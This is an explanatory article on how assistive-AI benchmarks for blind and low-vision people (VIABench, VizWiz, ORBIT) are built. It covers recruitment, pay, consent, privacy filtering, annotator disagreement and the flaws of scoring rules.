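# Building benchmarks for assistive AI with blind and low-vision people: recruitment, consent, recording and ground truth

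## What a benchmark for visual assistance measures, and who makes it

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use artificial intelligence (AI) to read labels, find objects and learn what is in front of them. Low vision is sight loss that glasses do not correct. Be My Eyes (2026), a company whose app connects BLV people with sighted helpers, puts their number at 340 million worldwide. The newer AI tools run on vision-language models, which take images or video along with text and answer in text. Some papers call these multimodal large language models. Researchers measure how well such a model does these tasks with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of inputs, expected answers and a scoring rule, so that every system is tested on the same material. In this field the inputs are photos or videos, usually with a question, and somebody has to take the pictures, ask the questions and decide the right answers.

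In an example from *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a sighted annotator playing the part of a blind user films a washing machine and, about 21 seconds into the video, asks for help checking how much time is left. The expected answer is "Please move the camera closer." Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) replied that the machine showed 25 minutes remaining. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) replied that the display was not readable from that angle. It told the user to bring the camera closer, centre the black control panel and tilt to reduce the glare, and warned about a cable on the floor.

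GPT-5 did better when measured against the expected answer. But if the annotator had stood half a metre nearer, the display would probably have been legible, the expected answer would have been a number, and asking for a better view would have been a poor reply. The same models would then have received different scores.

A different annotator might also have written a different expected answer for the same video. Liu and colleagues remark that Gemini "read the wrong number", so they apparently knew the right one, perhaps from a later moment in the recording. An annotator who could make out the digits might have given them as the expected answer, and GPT-5's caution would then have looked like a failure to read. The existing answer is an instruction to move the camera, so Gemini would probably have lost points even for the correct number, which does not resemble that instruction.

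Liu and colleagues credit both models with understanding that the user cannot see, whether or not they gave the right number. Two open models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did worse in this respect. They pointed out that the control panel showed the remaining time, which doesn't help someone who cannot see it. So there are at least two things to measure, whether the reply is true and whether a blind person can act on it, and a reply can pass on only one of them. An average score also gives a wrong number on a washing machine the same weight as one on a medicine packet, although the first wastes a trip to the laundry room and the second could do much more harm.

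### How BLV people get visual help

Benchmarks represent real uses, so it helps to know what those uses are. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available help into human services, AI apps for accessibility, and general-purpose AI tools. Many people use several of them.

Human help over a phone camera comes from volunteers or professionals. In March 2026 Be My Eyes (2026) announced that its app had passed 1 million BLV users and 10 million volunteers. A user taps the screen and a sighted volunteer answers by live video. Through the app's Service Directory, users can also reach company staff trained in visual description. Be My Eyes added the phone carrier Tracfone to the directory in August 2026. Wearers of Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses can make these calls hands-free by voice, and since March 2026 they have been able to call a private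 group of friends or relatives as well as a stranger. Aira instead employs professional visual interpreters. Partner organisations can cover the cost for their customers, students or employees, and everyone else chooses among paid plans, with some free minutes.

The AI apps mostly start from a photo. Microsoft's free *Seeing AI* reads text, describes photos and identifies products, and it beeps to help the user bring an object or a barcode into view. After the user takes a picture, Be My AI, the AI feature of the Be My Eyes app, may suggest taking another or calling a volunteer. According to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Winter Update Brings New Features*, the app's winter 2025 update lets users save a photo with its description and hear the replies without a screen reader, the software that speaks what is on a screen. Google's Lookout identifies nearby objects. Aira now sells a combination of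 AI and human help. Its Access AI describes a photo at once, and the user can then ask a human to verify the description.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also accept photos, though their makers did not design them specifically for blind users. Some now accept live video. In *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, Keverenge (2026) reported on 1 October that Google had begun releasing Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini Live assistant for BLV users on Android phones. It describes the camera view aloud as the user moves, takes follow-up questions, and asks the user to pan right, tilt down or step back when it needs a better view. Google developed it with Aira and more than 1,000 members of Aira's tester network. Keverenge lists appliance controls among its uses, and warns against relying on it for navigation or in place of a white cane.

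This is nearly the same as the washing machine problem, and it shows a limit of any recorded test. When a live assistant asks for a closer view, the user tries to provide one and may or may not succeed, but a benchmark's video stays the same whatever the model replies. Liu and colleagues deal with this by giving the model the expected replies from earlier turns, instead of its own, before asking for the next one. This keeps the dialogue consistent with the video, but it also means the model never has to recover from its own bad instruction.

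### Right answers and scores

Ground truth is whatever a benchmark treats as correct, and people decide what that is. It often takes the form of a reference answer, a written answer against which researchers score a system's reply. Some questions have several reference answers, which can differ without any being wrong. For example, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) shows a photo of a book with a question about its title. Nine of the ten reference answers are "dog years" and the other is "dog years: memoir".

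In another of their examples, which is harder to score, the question is "Where are my keys?" and the reference answer is that they are in the corner of the doormat, next to a slipper. A model answered "on mat". That is enough for a sighted person, who can glance at the mat and see the keys, but somebody searching by touch would want to know about the corner and the slipper. Whether "on mat" earns full marks, half or none depends on which users the scoring rule is designed for.

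A question is answerable if the image or video contains enough evidence to answer it. Benchmarks also need unanswerable questions, because blind photographers cannot check what they have caught in the frame. Karamolegkou and colleagues include a video with a question about what a parcel says, where the reference answer is that the video does not show enough to tell. A model answered "Amazon". This is a hallucination, a statement that the picture does not support. The model should have abstained, which means saying that it cannot give the information. It is not always clear whether a question is answerable. One annotator may pause the video on a large monitor and make out the digits on a display, while another sees only a grey blur. Whichever of them labels the question decides whether a model should try to read the display.

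Scoring brings in a further judgement. The older automatic methods count how far the words of a reply overlap with those of the reference, and Garg and colleagues object that a description can do well on such a measure while it gets the product wrong or leaves out the one detail that mattered. Many newer benchmarks use a model judge instead, an AI model that scores the answers of other models. For questions and for guidance tasks like the washing machine, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the reply and the reference answer and had it return a number from 0 to 1. The final score is the plain average,

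score = (1/N) × Σ s(reply, reference),

where N is the number of items and s is the judge's number for each. The judge compares two texts. It does not go back to the video, so a mistake in the reference answer goes straight into the score. GPT-5 was also one of the models under test, which means that it marked its own replies.

### Four decisions

Every such score depends on four decisions by the people who built the benchmark: whom to recruit and pay, what to record, whom to ask for permission, and who labels the material.

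Recruitment determines whose experiences a benchmark reflects. For a survey on product descriptions, Garg and colleagues recruited through the mailing lists of the National Federation of the Blind and the American Foundation for the Blind, as well as their own. Participants had to be English-speaking adults in the United States who used a screen reader and regularly used an AI tool to describe images. Each received a $20 gift card for about ten minutes. These criteria are sensible for studying how users fare with the tools, but they exclude anyone who tried the tools and gave up, and people with low vision who manage without a screen reader. Karamolegkou and colleagues recruited 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Companies can also recruit their own customers, as Aira does by offering free minutes to those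 who opt into its Build AI data collection programme. The exchange seems fair, but free minutes matter more to people who cannot afford the paid plan, so the offer may attract some customers more than others.

Deciding what to record includes choosing between still photos and video. A still photo records one attempt at aiming the camera. Egocentric video, filmed from the position of the person acting, for example by a chest or head camera, also records the approach, the near miss and the hand in front of the lens. Builders also choose between real errands and staged ones. Clear pictures are easier to label, so builders are tempted to throw out blurred or badly framed ones, but each picture they throw out makes the benchmark less like the photos that BLV people actually take.

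Researchers first need permission from an ethics board, the committee that approves research on people, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Garg and colleagues had their survey approved by their university's board and asked for each participant's consent before the first question. Consent is harder to handle for images. A data contributor, a person whose photos, videos or questions enter a dataset, may agree to share a recording without being able to check what is in it, such as a letter on the table. A camera worn in a shop also records bystanders, who never joined the study and whose presence the contributor may not know about.

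Sighted annotators usually label the pictures, writing down what the benchmark will count as correct. Some are crowdworkers, whom an online platform pays per small task, and others are students or staff of a labelling company. They differ in training and in time per picture, and most have never had to use a description in place of sight.

### Where BLV people take part

A benchmark "from blind people" can mean several things, because blind and low-vision (BLV) people may take part at five points: choosing the tasks, recording, asking the questions, labelling, and judging the answers. A project can have strong BLV participation at one point and none at another.

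The washing machine item is a good case for checking them one by one. Liu and colleagues chose their tasks after watching first-person videos by visually impaired people and reading the comments under them, so BLV people influenced the choice but did not make it. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked visually impaired people more directly, in a survey, to describe and rate uses for AI assistance, and then picked tasks from the replies. Visually impaired people shot most of the footage in Liu and colleagues' collection, but sighted annotators who had first labelled the real videos role-played the guidance videos, including the washing machine one and its request about the remaining time. The annotators also made up questions for some of the real videos, because questions by blind people were scarce, and tried to imagine what a blind person would want to know. That may work well enough for "Is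 there an escalator directly ahead of me?", but it works less well for needs that a sighted person does not think of.

Sighted people have to do some of the labelling, such as reading a distant display, but blind and low-vision people can do some of it too. A blind person who filmed a tin from the kitchen cupboard may know exactly what is in it, and a person with low vision may see part of the picture. Judging answers takes a different kind of knowledge. A blind judge can tell without seeing the washing machine that "visible on top of the machine" is useless advice, but needs someone else's account of the video to check whether the display really showed 25.

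## VizWiz: questions sent by blind app users and answered by crowdworkers

The photo of *Dog Years* with its ten reference answers comes from VizWiz, the first public dataset of pictures and questions from blind people. VizWiz began as an iPhone app, which Bigham, Jayant and colleagues described in *VizWiz* in 2010. A blind user took a picture, spoke a question about it and heard several answers read aloud. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the answers. To shorten the wait, the system began recruiting workers as soon as a user started taking a picture, and gave them old questions to answer until the new one arrived.

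Eleven blind iPhone users aged 22 to 55 tried the app for a week and asked 82 questions, of which 55 could be answered from the photo. Seventeen photos were too blurry and nine were too dark. Bigham and colleagues counted the first reply as correct for 71 of the 82 questions, but this included replies that accurately explained why a photo was unusable, for example because it was too blurry.

The first answer took a little over two minutes on average, and each question cost about seven cents. Half of the jobs paid one cent for answering three questions, and the rest paid two or three cents. At the workers' average of 36 seconds a question, these rates come to between 33 cents and a dollar an hour.

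A free public version of VizWiz followed on 31 May 2011. *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People* (Brady, Morris and colleagues, 2013) reports that 5,329 people used it in the first year and asked 40,748 questions. Users could send a question to crowdworkers, to an image recognition service with human backup, or to their own friends by email, Facebook or Twitter. The research group paid the crowdworkers, so users got free help in return for their photos.

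Brady and colleagues sorted a random 1,000 of these questions by type. About 41% were requests to identify something, 24% to describe something, such as the colour of a shirt, and 17% to read text aloud. Most of the rest were recordings with no usable question. Only 18% of the photos were free of faults in focus, lighting, framing and composition, although a person could usually tell what kind of thing was in the picture.

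### What users agreed to, and what the researchers removed

Of the first-year users, 74% agreed to a disclaimer that let the researchers use their questions and photographs. Brady and colleagues count consent by user rather than by photo, which suggests that people decided once for everything they would send. Someone who agreed in 2011 could hardly have foreseen what they would photograph in 2013, or what AI companies would later do with public photos.

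In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned four years of requests into a benchmark. They started with 72,205 questions from 11,045 users and kept only those from people who had agreed to anonymous sharing. Crowdworkers transcribed the recordings so that nobody could recognise a voice, and the researchers re-saved every image to remove metadata such as where it was taken. Two ethics committees, one of them an institutional review board, approved the release.

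The filtering took two rounds. First, crowdworkers rejected any photo with part of a face, a full name, an address, a bank card number or anything else that might identify the photographer. Then two of the researchers checked the remaining photos, also looking for clues that a crowdworker would probably miss, such as a face reflected in a monitor or a menu from a local restaurant. Somebody could combine the menu with a local library's list of blind members and work out who had sent the photo.

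Even the specialists often disagreed. In a trial on 1,000 questions, at least one of three specialists marked 64 for removal, but 44 of those were marked by only one. Most of these disagreements involved blurred or cluttered pictures. Gurari and colleagues responded by adding two categories for photos that looked suspicious, either because the scene might hide something private or because image processing might make a blur legible. Those two categories account for nearly half of what the researchers removed in the second round.

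| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| All requests over four years | | 72,205 |
| User had not agreed to sharing | 24,036 | 48,169 |
| Crowdworkers saw identifying information | 4,626 | 43,543 |
| Researchers saw or suspected a risk | 2,693 | 40,850 |
| Question missing or shorter than two words | 7,477 | 33,373 |
| No reason given | 2,200 | 31,173 |

The benchmark includes 43% of the original requests. The largest group of excluded requests came from users who had not consented, and the second largest had failed recordings. The researchers removed a smaller number, about 7,300, for privacy, but these were concentrated in a few kinds of task. They included questions about addressed mail, prescriptions and financial statements, which people badly need to read.

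Questions about mail did stay in the dataset, probably because in most of them nobody could read the address. *VizWiz VQA*, an online copy of part of the dataset with all ten answers to each question, includes "Who is this mail for?" Eight annotators called it unanswerable and the other two wrote that they did not know. A model trained on examples like this may learn to label every question about mail unanswerable, even when the user is holding a legible envelope. Gurari and colleagues knew of this gap and suggested filling it with artificial examples, so that no blind person has to publish a real bank statement.

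The filter also let some things through. One user, who may not have known what was in the frame, asked "what is this we taking a picture of?", and the answers in the public copy include "chest" and "cleavage".

### Ten answers and a score

The app's users had already received answers, but Gurari and colleagues collected new ones for the benchmark. Ten crowdworkers in the United States answered each question. Workers needed a record of more than 500 jobs, with 95% approved, and a willingness to see adult content. The researchers told them that blind people had taken the pictures and asked them to answer with a brief phrase, as most other people would. Workers who did not know something specific, such as a dog's breed, were asked to make their best guess.

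Workers could also write "unsuitable image" when the picture was too poor, or "unanswerable" when it did not contain the answer. Gurari and colleagues count both as unanswerable, and at least half of the ten annotators chose one or the other for 28.63% of the questions. Of all the answers, 67% are a single word. The paper's stated aim is that the answers "should represent common sense from sighted people".

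To score a model, the researchers took a rule from VQA, an earlier benchmark in which sighted crowdworkers wrote the questions:

accuracy = min(1, n/3),

where n is the number of annotators who gave exactly the same answer as the model. Three matches earn full marks, two earn 0.67 and one earns 0.33. (The usual scoring code applies the rule to every group of nine annotators out of the ten and averages the results, which brings one, two and three matches down to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.) The idea is reasonable. People describe the same thing in different ways, so an answer shouldn't need a majority, and three strangers are unlikely to type the same wrong phrase by accident.

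Suppose a blind person photographs a box of medicine and asks "What are these?" Two annotators make out the small print and correctly write "ibuprofen 200mg", five write "tablets", and three write "unanswerable".

| Model's reply | Matching annotators | Score |
|---|---|---|
| tablets | 5 | 1 |
| unanswerable | 3 | 1 |
| ibuprofen 200mg | 2 | 0.67 |
| ibuprofen | 0 | 0 |
| ibuprofen 200mg tablets | 0 | 0 |
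| pills | 0 | 0 |
| paracetamol 500mg | 0 | 0 |

The most useful reply loses a third of a mark, while the vague one and the refusal both get full marks. "Ibuprofen 200mg tablets" is the best description but scores zero because no crowdworker typed exactly that. The name of a different drug also scores zero, although that error could lead someone to take a drug they are allergic to. A developer who tunes a model to this score will therefore push it towards short, common phrases, and towards refusing when it could have read the label.

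Similar cases exist in the real data. In one question from the public copy, a user asks "Can you tell me what these are please?" One annotator wrote "citalopram 20mg tablets", naming an antidepressant and its strength. Two wrote "tablets", two wrote "pills" and three wrote "unanswerable". A model that read the label correctly would score 0.33, while one that answered "unanswerable" would score 1.

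Correct answers can also lose marks because annotators type them differently. When a user asked for the expiry date of a bus pass, six of the ten annotators read the same date, 8 July 2011, but typed it in four different ways. No more than two annotators typed the same version, so no correct date can score above 0.67. "Unanswerable" gets full marks because three annotators gave that answer.

Gurari and colleagues removed articles, punctuation and filler words from the annotators' answers and corrected the spelling. This makes "the tablets" match "tablets", but "pills" still doesn't match. Newer scoring methods are looser. *Benchmarking and Evaluating Generative Large Vision Language Models Against Traditional OCR*, a University of Delaware project that tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini among other systems, combined the VizWiz score with containment-based matching, in which a reply can count if it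 contains a reference answer. In the ibuprofen example, this would accept "ibuprofen 200mg tablets", but it would also give full marks to "paracetamol tablets" because that contains "tablets".

### Why the annotators disagree

At least three annotators gave the same answer for 88% of the questions. No reply can get full marks on the other 12%, so even a program that always gave the most popular answer would score only about 95%.

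In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019), Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari listed nine reasons why answers to the same visual question differ, and had people label about 45,000 questions from VizWiz and the VQA benchmark with those reasons. Six concern the picture or the question: the image is poor, it does not contain the answer, or the question is invalid, difficult, ambiguous or a matter of opinion. The other three concern the answers, which may be synonyms, differ in how specific they are, or be spam from careless workers.

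These reasons call for different remedies. "Tablets" and "pills" are synonyms, so a scoring rule could treat them as equal. "Tablets" and "citalopram 20mg tablets" differ in how specific they are, so the benchmark's builders would have to decide how much detail the user needed. When a user asked for the name of a drink, four annotators answered "irn bru" and three others included the words "sugar free". Both answers are true, but the better one depends on whether the user has diabetes, which the annotators could not ask.

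Some questions are also difficult to answer. When one user asked for the size of a television, eight annotators gave estimates from 15 to 32 inches. No two typed the same thing, partly because "32 inch" and "32 inches" count as different answers. Counting votes is a poor way to establish a measurement like this. The owner could have measured the television, but the people who sent the questions could not be contacted afterwards.

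For some questions, the annotators disagree about what the image shows. When a user asked about the colour and pattern of a shirt with a polo logo, ten annotators gave ten different answers, which mentioned white, brown, orange and red. Any reply to this question scores at most 0.33, and a wrong reply is very little evidence of how well a model recognises what is in an image.

A model's average score combines all of these types of disagreement. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether the model lost marks for misreading a label or for using the wrong synonym. This is a good reason to publish results by type of disagreement, or at least to check a sample of the failures by hand.

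### Longer answers, and who can judge them

One-word answers are also a poor match for current chatbots, which usually reply in sentences. Huh and colleagues studied longer answers in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024). Their dataset, VizWiz-LF, has 4,200 long answers to 600 VizWiz questions. Each question has seven answers, one from a human expert in describing images and six from different models. They labelled the purpose of each sentence and found that, besides answering the question, long answers also give explanations and suggest what the user might try next.

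Huh and colleagues then had both BLV and sighted people evaluate answers. The BLV evaluators judged how plausible the answers were, and found both the human and the generated ones plausible. The sighted evaluators, who could compare the answers with the photo, judged whether they were correct. The generated answers often contained hallucinations, especially when the photo was blurred or did not show what the user had asked about.

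This is worrying because real users, like the BLV evaluators, have only the words to go on. If an invented detail sounds as plausible as a true one, asking users whether they are satisfied with an answer will not reveal it. Huh and colleagues also tested whether different prompts could get models to abstain from unanswerable questions, which can at least be measured using the original ten answers.

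### Scores from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Gurari and colleagues tested three leading models on VizWiz that other researchers had trained on the VQA benchmark, and the models scored about 14%. Always answering "unanswerable" would have scored at least 28%, if both labels for unanswerable questions count as the same answer, as they seem to in the public copy. The models had learned to choose among the 3,000 most frequent VQA answers, and only 824 of those were among the 3,000 most frequent in VizWiz. After further training on VizWiz photos, the best model reached 47.5%.

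Gurari and colleagues calculated human performance as 75% by scoring each annotator's answer against the other nine. In the ibuprofen example, the same method gives 77%, because the five who wrote "tablets" score 1 each, the three who wrote "unanswerable" score 0.67 each, and the two who read the label correctly score 0.33 each. The 75% therefore measures how closely one crowdworker's answer matches the others', not the share of blind people's questions that a sighted helper can answer.

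The researchers turned the benchmark into a yearly challenge with a workshop at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. *VizWiz Grand Challenge Workshop at CVPR 2022* (Gurari, 2022) counts 72 teams across that year's three challenges. For the 2024 question-answering challenge, Le, Nguyen-Mau and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Vision-Language Models for Visual Question Answering in VizWiz Grand Challenge*, trained 33 versions of open models on VizWiz and submitted their most frequent answer to each question, giving some preference to the stronger models. They scored 75.54%, about the same as the human figure.

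Le and colleagues' own example shows that an answer can score well without telling the user what they need to know. A user asked "Can you tell me what this medicine is please?", and the system answered "night time". Five of the ten annotators wrote the same thing, so the answer earns full marks. One annotator wrote "night time cold medicine", which would have told the user what was in the packet but scores only 0.33. Voting among many models works well here because the benchmark's scoring also relies on a vote among many people, and they instructed each model to reply with a single word or phrase.

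The workshop continued in June 2025 (Gurari, 2025, *VizWiz Grand Challenge*) and June 2026 (Gurari and Prasad, 2026, *VizWiz Grand Challenge*), with a 2026 subtitle that covers videos as well as images. Neither announcement includes a winning model or a score. Wizwand's *Visual Question Answering on VizWiz (val-lite)* lists some newer figures from outside the challenge, compiled from research papers. They apparently cover a reduced set of the validation questions, which developers use to check models before the final test.

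| Date | System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Best existing model, not trained on VizWiz | Test set | 14.5% |
| 2018 | Best model after training on VizWiz | Test set | 47.5% |
| 2024 | LLaVA-1.6, trained on VizWiz | Test-dev | 72.76% |
| 2024 | Vote among 33 models trained on VizWiz | Test-standard | 75.54% |
| February 2026 | InternVL3 | Val-lite | 47.04% |
| February 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL | Val-lite | 53.7% |
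| February 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL with a method called DelimScaling | Val-lite | 54.36% |

Models are very unlikely to have become much worse between 2024 and 2026, even though their scores fell by about 20 points. The questions were different, and the 2024 systems had been trained on thousands of VizWiz answers, which helped them match how crowdworkers phrase things and how often they give up. The 2026 models are general ones and probably had no such training. If this explanation is right, the gap comes largely from how well the models match the crowdworkers' style of answering, and somebody choosing an assistant for a blind relative should give little weight to either score.

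### What the photos still represent

The requests are real, which is still fairly unusual. A user might have wanted to know what was in a tin, and sent the picture they managed to take. But not every request reflected a need. Brady and colleagues noticed that new users often photographed things they would have recognised by touch, such as a cane, presumably to see whether the app worked.

It is also hard to say whom the requests represent. The app collected no demographic information, so nobody can check whether it works equally well for older users or people with low vision. The 25 most active users asked an average of 283 questions each, while the median in a random sample of 100 users was four, so frequent users count for far more in any collection of questions. The active users' requests also changed over time, with requests for reading rising from 4% of sampled questions in their first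 week to 46% in their most recent week.

The photos are old. One shows a bus pass that expired in 2011, and several show computer screens running Windows 7. Participants in the 2010 trial blamed the iPhone's camera for their bad pictures. Phones have improved a great deal since, and apps now help with aiming. Blur and bad framing persist, however, and Garg and colleagues still found it worthwhile to relabel 1,859 of the product photos to test recent models.

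A second problem is that the photos have been public since 2018. Anyone can download the validation questions with all ten answers, and a company that trains a model on a large part of the internet may have included them by accident. The model could then score well on those questions partly because it memorized the answers.

Lastly, having human helpers answer the questions affected what people sent. More than half of the blind and low-vision people surveyed by Garg and colleagues said they would use only AI when privacy matters most, so today's AI tools probably receive pictures that few people would have shown to a stranger in 2012. Users also relied on human common sense. One participant in the 2010 trial asked about the colour of a neck pillow in a photo that showed two pillows, and trusted the helper to know which was which.

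Some users sent pictures as part of a continuing conversation. Brady and colleagues describe someone who wanted cooking instructions and sent pictures for more than ten minutes while crowdworkers explained which part of the box to photograph. The benchmark pairs each picture only with its own question. One question, "I cannot move the camera slightly closer to the monitor," sounds like a reply to a helper who had just asked for a closer view. Nine annotators labelled it unanswerable, and the tenth wrote "yes".

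## ORBIT: blind people film their own belongings at home

ORBIT is a dataset of videos from BLV people. In 2020 and early 2021, the ORBIT team asked contributors to film things they owned, taught them how, and asked for a new recording when one was unusable. Nobody could go back to the VizWiz users and ask them to measure the television or retake the photo.

The videos are for developing teachable object recognisers. An ordinary recogniser can find a mug, but it can't identify which mug belongs to the user, and it may not recognise white canes at all. With a teachable one, the user films a few short videos of an object and types a name for it. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a model on many people's objects so that it learns well from a handful of examples. A new user then films their own keys, wallet and cane,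 and the model adjusts to those videos. Finally, the user points the phone at a new scene, and the model picks one of that user's objects for every frame of video.

This avoids the problem with "pills" and "tablets", because the owner decides the right answer by naming the object before filming it. Misspelt names, such as one contributor's "apple wath" and another's "white came", work as well as correct ones because the model only has to choose from the user's own list.

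### Filming without sight

Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues (2021), in *Disability-first Dataset Creation*, chose video because a single photo can miss the object, while a video of several hundred frames will probably include some that show it. They first visited eight BLV people at home and tried different ways of filming. Some of these participants panned across a scene and stopped once the object came into view, which they could do because they had put it there themselves. A model trained on such videos could learn that objects always appear at the end.

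The instructions that came out of these visits explain how to aim the camera by touch. The contributor puts the object on a clear surface and keeps one hand next to it as an anchor. With the other hand, they bring the phone as close as possible to the object, start recording and slowly draw the phone back to their body at shoulder height. They then turn the object, return the phone to the anchor hand and repeat the movement for the other sides. An iPhone and iPad app, which worked with Apple's screen reader, ticked every five seconds to signal when to turn the object.

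Contributors made two kinds of video. Clean videos show the object alone. Contributors had to film each clean video of an object on a different surface, because a model trained only on videos of keys on the kitchen table might learn to recognise the table. Clutter videos show the object among other things, as it would be when somebody is looking for it. In the benchmark's main test, the model learns a user's objects from the clean videos and has to recognise them in the clutter videos.

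At first contributors filmed cluttered scenes in two ways, by drawing the phone back from an anchor hand and by panning. A model that Theodorou and colleagues tested scored 46.32% on the drawn-back videos and 27.20% on the panned ones, where the object was out of view most of the time. They dropped panning, so contributors had one less technique to learn. But somebody who has lost their keys doesn't know where to put an anchor hand and has to sweep the phone across the room. The benchmark therefore leaves out the filming closest to a real search, which probably makes its scores higher.

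### Recruitment and pay

The team began in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2020. They advertised on social media and through personal contacts, a charity for blind children and young adults, and a college for blind students. Later they emailed the users of an assistive device and offered £10 for each referred friend who finished. They hoped for 100 contributors and got 48. Of another 64 people who had shown interest but filmed nothing, 43 gave up after receiving the instructions and 21 after installing the app.

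The workload was probably part of the reason. Contributors were supposed to film ten objects eight times each, but only two people handed in ten complete objects, and seventeen did not complete any. The £50 voucher was for people who completed the collection, so under a strict reading only two would have earned it, though the team presumably gave it to more.

For the second phase, the researchers tested how far they could reduce the contributors' work. Training on five objects per person instead of up to eleven lowered a model's accuracy from 46.32% to 41.18%, which they accepted. Accuracy hardly changed between four and six clean videos per object, so they asked for five. They advertised in several English-speaking countries, partly through podcasts for BLV technology users. In the last round, a charity recruited people through its prepare-for-work programme.

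| | Summer 2020 | Autumn 2020 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects requested per person | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos requested per person | 80 | 35 | 35 |
| Reward for finishing | £50 voucher | £25 donation to a charity | £25 or equivalent, paid to the contributor |
| Contributors | 48 | 21 | 31 |
| Objects submitted | 390 | 96 | 175 |
| Videos submitted | 3,448 | 423 | 957 |

The donation was meant to stress the benefit to the community, but several contributors complained that they wanted to be paid for their work. Their complaint was reasonable, since the researchers and the company that later labelled the videos were presumably paid. When the charity paid people directly, the average rose from 20 videos per person to 31. This is only weak evidence that pay caused the increase, because the charity also chose the people and gave them technical help.

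People who completed a full set of videos received about 63 pence per video in the first phase and 71 pence in the second. These figures don't account for the time they spent studying the instructions, dealing with crashes or filming again after a rejection. An hourly rate would cover that time and would be fairer to people who film slowly, but the researchers would have to trust people's own records or log their use of the app. Paying per video is easier to check, but it encourages people to film too much. Some ORBIT contributors already filmed extra videos without being paid for them, because they worried about quality. A voucher for finishing is the simplest option to run, but the worst for people who stop partway, such as after 60 of 80 videos.

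*The ORBIT India Dataset* (India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project that used the same method. Between July and December 2023, 12 BLV people in India filmed 76 objects. As compensation, they could choose 500 rupees (about £5) or six months' use of the app's finding feature. Filming took 3.5 hours on average, so the cash came to about £1.40 an hour. Three people had access to the finding feature, and neither of the two whom the researchers interviewed had used it. Garg and colleagues paid $20 for a ten-minute survey in the United States, which is more than 60 times as much per hour. Differences in living costs could not justify a gap that large.

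Recruiting through charities, mailing lists and podcasts is a sensible way to reach BLV people, because there is no general register to sample from. But it mostly reaches people who are already connected to these channels. Theodorou and colleagues were surprised at how many of their first contributors seemed to be older, tech-savvy users of AI apps. Participation also required a recent iPhone and a stable internet connection, and most contributors lived in rich countries.

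India and colleagues moved the app to Android, which more than 90% of smartphone users in India have, and translated it into Hindi. They recruited through email lists and WhatsApp groups on disability rights, jobs and assistive technology. Even so, the 12 contributors were all aged 18 to 37, nine were men, and they had used smartphones for nine years on average. The group was this narrow partly because applicants had to have used TalkBack, Android's screen reader, regularly for at least a year and have about 600 MB of mobile data to download the app and upload the videos.

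Working online and from home spares people a trip to a laboratory and lets them film in the places where they would use a recogniser. But they have to sort out technical problems alone. Half of the Indian contributors reported phones that overheated or ran out of battery. India and colleagues suggest public Wi-Fi points, shared devices and help in person. These cost more than a mailing list but would bring in people whom the online method misses.

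### How a video gets rejected

Suppose a contributor wants to add a wallet. When they first opened the app, they read about the study and consented to take part, including to the public release of their videos. They type "wallet", put the wallet on the kitchen table and film it as instructed. On the third turn, a bank card slides half out, with the owner's name facing the camera. The contributor feels that the wallet is in the right place, hears the ticks and uploads the video. The app lists it as "not yet checked".

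A researcher then watches the video. Theodorou and colleagues required that neither the video nor the object's name contain personal information or anything offensive, and that the object be visible at some point. They set no other requirement for picture quality because they wanted models to cope with blur and bad framing. Here the wallet is visible, but so is the name on the card, so the video fails. The server deletes it, and the contributor is asked to film the wallet again. In the first phase, these requests went out in weekly emails. For the second phase, the team added notifications in the app and hired someone just to check videos, so that contributors heard back sooner.

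The contributor now has to empty the wallet or turn the card over, and film all sides again. In a few cases the team avoided this by trimming the video, such as one of a car whose number plate was visible only at the beginning and the end. Trimming every video would have taken too long.

Checking 100 videos took about an hour, or 36 seconds each, which is long enough to watch most of them once. A check like this should catch a bank card but might miss a face reflected in a kettle. The Indian project's team was much more thorough, going through every frame, blurring personal details in 68 videos and marking the frames where the object was missing. This took 300 hours for 587 videos, or about half an hour each, roughly seven times as long as all the contributors together had spent filming.

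Indian contributors got feedback within 24 to 48 hours, with comments on light and position and the reason for any rejection. A video failed if the object was out of frame for more than half of it, which was a stricter standard than ORBIT's. Contributors appreciated the feedback, and it probably made them better at filming, but a recogniser will also have users who have never had such coaching.

### Which people, objects and videos remain

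The full ORBIT collection has 4,733 videos of 588 objects from 97 people. For the benchmark, Massiceti and colleagues kept only objects with at least two clean videos and one clutter video. This removed 101 objects, including every object from 20 people. They also removed panned and very short videos, which left 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 people.

The researchers merged contributors who had only one object left with others, making 67 "users" with at least three objects each. They used 44 for training, 6 for checking models during development and 17 for the final test. Test users needed at least five objects, because choosing between two would be too easy. This rule makes technical sense, but it means the final scores come from people who understood the instructions, owned a suitable phone and kept going through dozens of recordings. The benchmark can't show whether the same recogniser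 might work much worse for somebody who gave up after one object.

The choice of objects also depends on what is easy to film. Keys, canes, wallets and headphones were among the most common. In the first phase, the team asked everyone to film two large or immovable objects, but nearly half of the contributors filmed none. The second phase did not include this request, and 43 of its 52 contributors filmed none. Two of the Indian contributors tried to film large objects such as a bicycle but could not get them into the frame properly. A good ORBIT score therefore mainly reflects how well a model recognises small objects.

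Privacy also influenced the choice. One woman in India chose not to film her house and car keys because she worried that a number on them might be visible. Keys are among the things people most want help finding, so leaving them out is a loss. A father filmed mostly when his child was out of the way, because the boy would grab the phone or the object and run off. Footage of rooms without people passes the checks more easily, but those rooms are quieter than the ones where people usually lose things.

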